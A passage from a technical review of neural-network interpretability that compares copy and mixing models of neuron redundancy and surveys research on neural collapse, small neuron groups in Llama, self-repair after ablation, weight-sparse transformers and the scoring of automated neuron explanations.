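Nanda and colleagues ran three further experiments to explain why random subsets work. In one, they used CKA to compare two random subsets and found that subsets above a certain size were highly similar.

Both models predict this. The formula of Chun and colleagues, extended to two non-overlapping random subsets of *k* neurons each, gives

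$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (\gamma - 1)/k}$$

where γ is the layer's effective number of dimensions. With γ = 86, the figure for ResNet50 on aircraft, two subsets of 410 neurons should have a CKA of about 0.83. (Subsets drawn independently would share about 82 neurons, which raises it a little.) If the neurons vary equally, only γ and *k* matter. A layer with 86 independent concepts in equal numbers of copies would give the same result as a layer that mixes 86 equally strong signals, so this experiment can't separate the models.

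High similarity between subsets is still evidence against a layer of unrelated neurons, because Raju's rotation showed that random halves hardly agree when the coordinates are uncorrelated. This evidence doesn't depend on what information a downstream task requires. But subsets can also agree because their neurons encode related concepts. If one half contains the bed neuron and the other the pillow neuron, both will represent two bedrooms as similar.

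In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets of neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Each component is a weighted sum of all the neurons. Once the subsets contained more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, they did about as well as the same number of top components.

At 20% of the layer, random neurons match the directions that capture the most variation, probably because both sets contain nearly everything the probe can use for an easy task. Each set has 410 components, several times the effective dimension of 86. A layer with 20 identical neurons for each of 102 concepts would also produce a near tie, because 102 components would capture everything and 410 random neurons would miss only about 1% of the concepts.

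Random subsets of neurons did better than random projections of the same size, which is harder to explain. A random projection replaces the layer with *m* random weighted sums of all its neurons, with the weights drawn from a normal distribution.

Neither model predicts that real neurons will do better than random projections. In the mixing model, neurons are already random sums of the signals, so further mixing should make little difference. In the copy model, projections should do better. With ten copies of each of 204 concepts, 410 random sums are enough to recover all 204, while 410 random neurons include no copy of about 11% of them. The advantage of real neurons may therefore come from how the probe was trained.

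A projection from 2,048 neurons to 2,048 random sums helps separate the two explanations. It is almost certainly invertible, so it loses no information, and any remaining gap must come from how the probe was trained. There is good reason to expect a gap, because a square random projection stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the average squared stretch is 1, about 6% of directions shrink to less than a tenth of their length. Plain gradient descent learns along those directions over a hundred times more slowly, and the probes had only the short, fixed training described earlier.

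Training may explain less of the gap for small projections. If a task depends on only a few dozen signals, projecting the layer to 410 numbers distorts them much less. The gap may also arise because a few neurons have large activations unrelated to the task. Every random sum includes those neurons, while a random fifth of the layer leaves each one out four times in five. A probe can learn to cancel a few such neurons, but this also takes training. The advantage of random subsets over projections is therefore weak evidence that neurons hold information in a special way.

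### Neural collapse

Research on a phenomenon called neural collapse gives a reason why copies might appear. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, describe its usual three signs, which appear in the last layer late in training:

- The representations of all training images in a class become nearly identical.
- The average representations of the classes move as far apart as possible.
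- The output weights for each class line up with that class's average.

In the standard form, the class averages are spaced evenly around their common center, like the three directions at 120 degrees in the example of superposition. ReLU changes this because it prevents negative activations. Min and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network trained on data of a certain kind, the directions of the class averages become perpendicular to each other and have no negative coordinates. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) had found the same structure, under a further condition, in a simplified model whose features can take any values before the ReLU.

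This has a direct consequence for single neurons. Let *u* and *v* be the averages of two classes. They are perpendicular if

$$u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d = 0$$

When no number is negative, this sum can be zero only if every term is zero, which means that no neuron is active on average for both classes. In a fully collapsed layer of this type, each neuron responds to at most one class, and the neurons for a class work like copies, as in the copy model.

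A CIFAR10 network with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer would have about 51 neurons per class if all of them were in use and the classes had equal shares. A random fifth of the layer would then have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of missing a given class. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes would leave only about two per class, and a random fifth would include neurons for only about 36% of the classes. This fits Doimo and colleagues' finding that subsets are interchangeable in wide CIFAR10 networks but not in ImageNet networks.

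But an ordinary ImageNet network is unlikely to be fully collapsed. Neural collapse develops when training continues after the network classifies its training images perfectly, and even the widest ResNet50 that Doimo and colleagues trained never reached that point. Transfer also suggests that the collapse is incomplete and that useful differences between images remain. ImageNet has very few flower classes, so a layer that recorded only the ImageNet class could hardly help to distinguish 102 kinds of flower.

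Without a restriction such as ReLU, the perpendicular arrangement doesn't guarantee interpretable neurons. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) proved that, in a model with freely adjustable features, the class averages change from the evenly spaced arrangement to a perpendicular one as the penalty on the output layer's constants increases. But rotating all the averages together keeps them perpendicular and can spread every class over every neuron. The same arrangement can therefore fit either the copy model or the mixing model, depending on how it lines up with the neurons.

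### Experiments that could separate the models

The simplest improvement is to test specific concepts instead of ten broad classes, and to look at each random subset separately. Suppose one trains a probe for "striped petals" on many random subsets, each containing a fifth of a layer's neurons. If ten neurons each carry a copy of the concept, the probe should work well on about 89% of the subsets and perform near chance on the other 11%. If all the neurons mix the same signals, it should do slightly worse on every subset than on the full layer.

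Average accuracy hides this difference, and so does testing only a few subsets. With ten copies, at least one of five subsets would fail completely only 43% of the time, while five or six of 50 subsets should. The test pictures also have to prevent a probe from succeeding by detecting some other feature. If striped petals appear only on one yellow flower, a probe can succeed by detecting yellow instead of stripes.

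One could also find the detectors for a concept in the whole layer and count how many are in each random subset. In the copy model, a probe should fail on exactly those subsets that contain none. A stricter test would be to remove every known detector and train a new probe on the rest of the layer. One could start by removing the 37 ResNet neurons that matched "airplane." If they hold the only copies, the new probe should recognize airplanes poorly. If it still recognizes them well, other neurons must carry the concept or something closely related to it. One should choose the detectors on one set of images and test on another, and compare the result with removing 37 random neurons.

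Neuroscientists also have a test that doesn't require labels for individual neurons. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* describes each neuron by its weights for seven patterns of activity. The test measures the angles between each neuron's list of weights and the most similar lists in the population, then compares them with the angles for random lists. Copies would form tight clusters with small angles. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* expresses the result of a similar test as an index:

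$$\mathrm{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta_{\text{random}} - \theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}}$$

where each θ is a typical angle between neighbors. The index is 0 for random mixtures and 1 for exact copies. For 2,380 cells, it was between 0.67 and 0.70, which suggests that the cells fall into distinct groups. In an artificial network, one could use each neuron's average activation for every class, reduced to a few dimensions. A high index would show that the neurons form groups, but someone would still have to find out whether each group responds to a recognizable concept.

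Rotating the layer before drawing the subsets would test the alignment of concepts with neurons more directly. Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, explain why this matters. They prove that a random subset of *k* coordinates preserves the distances between *N* points to within a fraction ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$k \ge \frac{c^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{N^2}{\delta}$$

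In this formula, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and *c* measures how unevenly a vector is spread over its coordinates. *c* is 1 if all coordinates have the same size and equals the total number of coordinates if only one is active. For 1,000 points, an error of 20% and a 5% chance of failure, about 210 coordinates are enough when *c* is 1, but the guarantee requires about 1,890 when *c* is 3. If only one coordinate is active, a random fifth of the coordinates captures either the whole vector or none of it.

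A random rotation spreads each vector over all the coordinates. If the layer is already a random mixture, rotating it should not change how well random subsets transfer. If it has ten copies of each of 204 concepts, rotation should help, because 410 rotated coordinates are enough to recover every concept. If all 2,048 neurons carry unrelated concepts, rotation should make a subset lose part of every concept instead of losing some concepts completely.

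Gao and colleagues made a comparison like this with their monkey recordings. For a given level of distortion, they needed about as many randomly chosen neurons as random sums of all the recorded neurons, which is expected under the mixing model. They measured distances between patterns of activity, so they used no probe. Nanda and colleagues came close to the same test with random projections, but their projections also stretched the activations, which a pure rotation doesn't do.

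The rotation has to be thorough. Lim and Durrant used a single reflection, which is faster to compute, on very sparse data from drug discovery, and it lowered *c* only from about 71 to 67 in one part of the dataset. The probes also need enough training before we can learn anything about the neurons by comparing subsets. With the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights, the best probe on the full layer has exactly the same accuracy before and after a rotation, so if the two full-layer accuracies differ, the probes need more training.

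## Small groups of neurons that share a function in language models

The copy and mixing models describe how an entire layer might store its concepts. In language models, researchers have also found small groups of neurons that share a function and are often spread over several layers. The model may depend on such a group even if it works without any one of the group's neurons.

### How to score a group

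Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should continue with "does" and not "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They measured *m*, the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verb forms. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on *m*, took the top of the ranking as the group *C*, and scored it on new sentences:

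$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*m*(*M*) is the result for the intact model, and *m*(∅) is the result with every neuron fixed at its mean. *m*(*C*) is the result when only the group keeps its real activations, and *m*(*C̄*) is the result when the group is fixed at its means and everything else works normally. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good.

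Suppose *m* is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with every neuron set to its mean. If *m* is 3.8 with only the group intact, the group's faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If *m* is 0.7 with only the group removed, its completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06.

Both scores are used because neurons can be redundant. If a model had two separate groups that could each do the whole job, each would have a faithfulness of 1. Each would also have a completeness of 1, because the other group could still do the job after it was removed. If a group has high faithfulness and low completeness, the remaining neurons cannot fully do the job.

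About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons in total (32 layers of 14,336). The group may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence where it matters.

The size of a group depends heavily on which numbers one counts as neurons. An MLP combines its 14,336 activations into a shorter output vector, and earlier work often treated the coordinates of that output as the neurons. With the same ranking method, groups made of activations were about 100 times smaller than groups made of output coordinates. This is expected because only the activations are a privileged basis. Failure to find small groups in MLP outputs is therefore only weak evidence about the neurons inside the MLP.

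Arora and colleagues also studied questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential neurons and used written descriptions to sort 23 of them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" cluster did not alter the model's top answer, so a sensible description did not always predict a cluster's effect. Rescaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" cluster could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

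### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text to search for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are repeatedly important together, instead of choosing a task such as subject-verb agreement in advance. They used about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

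1. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's top choice for the next word, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. With *h* for the neuron's activation and *p* for the probability of the top choice, the estimate is

$$a = \left| h \cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} \right|$$

2. They connected two neurons in a graph if both were influential on the same prompts far more often than chance would predict. If each of two neurons is influential on 1% of ten million prompts, chance alone predicts about 1,000 prompts in common, give or take 32. A count of 1,300 would be more than nine standard deviations too high, which is above their cut-off of eight.
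3. They used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into densely connected communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the groups by ablation on another ten million prompts.

The tests measure how far an ablation moves the model's probabilities for the next word, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

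Here *p*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* in the intact model and *q*(*w*) is its probability after the ablation. If the intact model was certain of one word, a divergence of 0.2 means the word's probability fell to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means it fell to about 50%.

A group counts as explaining a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests. Setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero must cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero must also cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need. Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero except the group's must cause a divergence of no more than 0.2. In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few "always on" neurons, which are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

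At least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts. A single group explained four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and twelve or more on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain a layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Some of this coverage could arise by chance, because the researchers tried many groups and many combinations of layers on each prompt, and one success was enough. To estimate how much, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3%, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real groups are clearly better, but passing on one prompt is weak evidence that a group has a function, and passing on thousands of similar prompts is much more convincing.

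Nearly 90% of prompts had no group that passed the tests, and the groups only partly explain the rest. The tests leave the attention heads and all other layers intact, and they cover only the last position in the prompt. A group that adds two numbers might depend on neurons at earlier positions that prepared those numbers. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one group at each setting, although a neuron could belong to several. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on what small groups can explain.

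The groups mostly do simple things. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of these groups, and suppressing one particular word accounted for another 19.5%. Only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, though these included groups for addition and multiplication. Grammar groups made up 2.9% of the sorted groups but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts those groups covered, because a rule of grammar applies in many sentences.

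### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the grammatical groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Removing the group changes the most likely next word to "crucial".

The group has six neurons in the part of the model that Shilov and colleagues studied most closely, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They chose 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed the tests. On these prompts, removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, and keeping only the six plus four "always on" neurons gave a median divergence of 0.053.

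Removing the six neurons caused a divergence of 4.99, more than the median of 3.15 caused by removing nearly all 86,016. The remaining neurons must therefore push some predictions further from the original once the group is gone. They may keep promoting words like "crucial" with nothing to counteract them. Setting the six neurons to zero may also act as a false signal, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The divergence of 4.99 therefore doesn't measure only what the six neurons contribute.

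To see how the group's neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tested all 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways of keeping or removing its members. They set the other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero, except the "always on" ones. The table gives the mean divergence for some of these subsets. The last column is an invented tally that gives 8 votes to the neuron in layer 14, 7 to the one in layer 5, 4 to the one in layer 12, and 4 to the other three combined.

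| Members kept (by layer) | Mean divergence | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 | 23 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 | 15 or more |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 11 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 | 8 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 8 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 4 |
| none | 4.56 | 0 |

No single member is necessary. Even the neuron in layer 14, which can perform most of the function alone, makes almost no difference when the other five are present. But the members are not identical, since the neuron in layer 14 does far better alone than the neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13 do together. Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as redundant voting. The description fits because about 15 votes are enough to decide the outcome, and any five of the six members have at least that many. The vote counts are not exact, since they put the neurons in layers 12 and 14 slightly ahead of those in layers 5 and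 12, while the second pair did at least as well in the experiment.

The neurons in layers 5 and 14 are a clear example of the pairs Meyes and colleagues looked for. Removing either one alone adds at most about 0.01 of divergence, but removing both adds 0.59.

Other groups can depend on a single member. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" after "should check the", but without the group it predicts "location". When Shilov and colleagues ran the same subset experiment on this group, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a word, a divergence that large would mean the word's probability had fallen below 0.1%. This neuron is effectively necessary, at least on the 100 prompts tested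 and with the rest of those layers' MLP neurons removed. The "an" group therefore can't be taken as typical, and researchers have to test each group to find out how replaceable its members are.

### Why this is not diffused redundancy

The "an" group is redundant, but its redundancy is confined to a few particular neurons. Six of the 86,016 neurons matter a great deal, whereas under diffused redundancy no choice of six should matter much. A random set of six would include at least one of these six only about once in 2,400 draws. If one kept a random fifth of the neurons in these layers, all six would be removed about 26% of the time.

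The experiments also measure different things. A newly trained probe, like those of Nanda and colleagues, could probably detect from many different sets of neurons that the last word was "an", since that word is the input at that position. The group's function is to use this widely available information to make certain next words more likely.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast between chosen and random sets, though their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. They trained a probe to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would solve a problem, and picked the 1% of coordinates in a layer that the probe relied on most. Setting these to zero in one layer lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer. Setting a random 1% to zero lowered it only to 74.6%.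 Performance on factual questions, which they tested in only one layer, hardly changed when the chosen coordinates were set to zero. But Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large values. Removing such coordinates could disrupt a model regardless of what information they carry.

### Compensation by later components

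Removing a group of neurons may do little damage because other parts of the model compensate. After a removal, later parts of a language model often change their output in a way that restores some of the original prediction, which researchers call self-repair. In the subset experiment on the "an" group, the other MLP neurons in the same layers were set to zero and couldn't compensate, but attention heads and other layers still could.

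The best-studied example involves attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and three heads contribute much of the preference for that answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and these backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

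A backup that does nothing until it is needed looks the same in the intact model as a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each component's behavior in the intact model can always tell the two apart. They instead measure the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after the three main heads have been removed, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect in the second case. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

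Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that many later components already counteract the signal in the intact model and do so less when the signal shrinks, rather than switching on after a removal. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for "true" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. If we removed the first neuron and the later one still subtracted 2, the total would be −2. But the later neuron subtracts only in response to the first, so the total is 0, which looks like a repair of 2 points.

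They tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. In Llama 3 8B it was a single neuron. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured the contribution *E* of later components. If those components switched on only after a loss, *E* should stay flat and then rise. Instead it mostly followed a straight line:

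$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results well at two intermediate strengths. But Ahmad and colleagues picked components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may not be representative of later components in general.

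The two explanations can be reconciled. A component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is removed. It follows the straight line exactly, but it would look like a dormant backup to anyone who compared only the intact and ablated models.

Compensation also seems to weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the task with Mary and John on six Pythia models that had the same training data. They removed attention heads that had been contributing 0.5 to the score for the right name, and split the harm *H* that remained at the output into parts:

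$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the lost contribution of 0.5. *R* is the relief when heads that normally suppress the right name suppress it less, *B* is the change in all other components, and *N* is a correction for the model's final rescaling step. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not restored. One reason is that the smallest model had much more suppression to reduce, about 1.1 compared with 0.2 in the largest. On this task, ablation therefore hides more of a component's contribution in a small model than in a large one.

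Some of this opposition is part of normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream in runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written, and larger contributions led to larger reversals. Removing a neuron in such a model also removes some of the correction that its output would have caused, so the final change can be smaller than the neuron's output would suggest.

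### Models trained to have few connections

Ordinary training does not specifically encourage a language model to keep a function in a few neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) encouraged this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, until as few as one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

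The researchers trained the sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one model used two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

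Removing these circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Even so, in the more complex tasks some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. According to Barez and colleagues, keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

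Searching for small circuits can also produce misleading ones. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on most tasks, then tested the method on the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had presumably never learned the task. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", required about 10 components. Some components also responded to different things in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

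One possible reason, suggested in a comment on Drori's post, is that someone choosing which of very many components to remove can pick removals whose errors happen to cancel out in the desired way. The commenter suspects that recent work on neurons has the same problem. It should be less serious for the groups of Shilov and colleagues, who grouped neurons that were influential together and then tested the groups on new prompts without adjusting the members to pass. The 3% coverage of the shuffled groups gives some idea of how often a group passes without being a real unit. The prompts where the "an" group passes closely match the prompts that end in "an", which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

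In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time, so they did not have to choose tasks or circuits. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short rule for where in a text this changed the predictions, and checked the rule on new text. Rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. One neuron in the first model responded mainly to numbers. Some of its nine incoming weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, so "detects numbers" was a fair label for the neuron but summarized several narrower functions.

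Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active instead of how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its five layers had 8,192 MLP neurons, of which only eight could be active at a time. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a group of at most 50 neurons that gave the model's chosen word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median group had 12. Small groups are less surprising here than in Llama because so few neurons are active at once. Descriptions of the neurons written by a language model predicted with 87% accuracy when the neurons were active, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting text.

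Korznikov and colleagues then trained a narrower, ordinary MLP to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each neuron in the narrow MLP combined the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse one. Neurons with clear individual roles and neurons that mix many roles can therefore compute the same function. Which kind a layer has depends on how many neurons it contains and how many may be active at once.

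## What redundancy means for explanations of single neurons

Even when every neuron has a clear role, several neurons can share it, so a correct label for one neuron may fit others too. How much this matters depends on what the label means. "This neuron detects beds" has at least three readings:

- **Activity:** the neuron is active for beds and not for other things.
- **Contribution:** when the neuron is active, it pushes the network towards answers like "bedroom".
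- **Location:** the network keeps the concept "bed" here, so this is the place to read it, change it or remove it.

Even without redundancy, knowing when a neuron is active may not show what it contributes. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of a 2023 study, gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. That description is correct whether the neuron indicates that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

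Redundancy mainly undermines the location reading, which says that the network represents a concept in one particular neuron. When the bed neuron has an exact copy with the same weight, as in the earlier example, it is still active for the same pictures, but the network no longer represents beds in that neuron alone.

The contribution reading holds only in part, because "contribution" can mean two things. With *a<sub>i</sub>* for the neuron's activation, *w<sub>i</sub>* for its weight and *F* for the network's output,

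$$\text{direct contribution} = w_i a_i \qquad\qquad \text{effect on the output} = F(\text{all neurons}) - F(\text{all except } i)$$

A copy of a neuron can reduce the neuron's effect on the output to zero, because that effect depends on the rest of the network. The copy can't change the neuron's direct contribution, which involves no other neuron in the layer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make a related point about sparse autoencoders. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it. In their example, three neurons are active for every tiger, and one of the three is also active for cars. A search for neurons that cover "tiger" finds the neuron that is also active for cars, but "tiger" describes it only partly. Finding the neurons for a concept and finding the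 concept for a neuron are therefore separate tasks that can give different answers.

### Automated explanations and their scores

Large networks have too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in the full paper behind OpenAI's summary:

1. An explainer model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation for each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description.
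2. A simulator model reads the description and some other texts, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *â<sub>t</sub>* and the real ones *a<sub>t</sub>*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

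A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations. The score tests only how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activity. An exact copy of the neuron would get the same score, and so would a neuron with the same activations that no later layer uses. OpenAI acknowledges that the method does not cover a neuron's effects on later computation.

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The explanations also did worse than ones written by people.

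Later systems score much higher. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the best score. On a sample that people had also labeled, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Selecting candidates by score probably gave the automatic descriptions an advantage. But a low score can also result from a poor description. Five candidates for one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best was a list of word fragments such as "ab" and "stab".

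In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report average scores of 0.39 to 0.52 for layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen3 4B. They give each neuron several descriptions and revise each one up to five times based on its score. The revisions raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. These results cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer tested, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.61.

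The choice of texts also affects the score. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on the five texts that activated it most and five random ones. Suppose each text has 64 tokens, and the neuron is equally active on six tokens in each of the top five texts and inactive on all other tokens. A rule that predicts equal activity on every token of the top five texts and none in the random five has a correlation of 0.22 with the real activations, even though it treats all tokens in the same text alike.

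Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried that rule on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't know which texts were the top five, so this doesn't mean it used the rule. The explanations do contain information, since a newer simulator averaged 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. But 0.197 is a low score when just knowing which texts activate the neuron is enough to score 0.227.

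Neurons may also not be the easiest directions to explain. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), neurons in one layer had an average explanation score of 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimized for a high score averaged 0.718. So some weighted sums of neurons are much easier to explain than typical neurons. Because these directions were optimized, the comparison doesn't show that random directions are at least as easy to explain as neurons.

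### Testing the explanations directly

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 explanations both by observation and by intervention. For the observational test, they sampled 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8, the best 0.6% or so. They wrote sentences containing phrases that fit each explanation and also collected phrases that activated the neuron. They then measured

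$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{phrases that fit and activate}}{\text{phrases that fit}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{phrases that fit and activate}}{\text{phrases that activate}}$$

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active for "Philadelphia". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for random pairings of neurons and explanations.

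An explanation can do badly on the observational test despite a nearly perfect simulation score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only for "2000" but whose explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", a sample of five random texts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the simulation score will almost never reveal the error. The observational test reveals it immediately because half of the test phrases contain "2001".

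Their test is strict in counting any activation above zero. The explainer was given only strong activations, so part of the low recall may come from weak activations that were not in its input. Even so, a description that omits weak activations is incomplete.

Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognize each concept from groups of neurons in the same layer. The table gives the F1 scores.

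| Neurons given to the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the most similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

A single neuron with the right label is far better than a random one, but 16 random neurons are almost as good as 16 with matching labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger groups add little because the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Another reason, suggested by how well random groups perform, is that much of the information is also available outside the labeled neurons. The labels therefore help to find neurons that respond to a concept, but they don't locate all the information about it.

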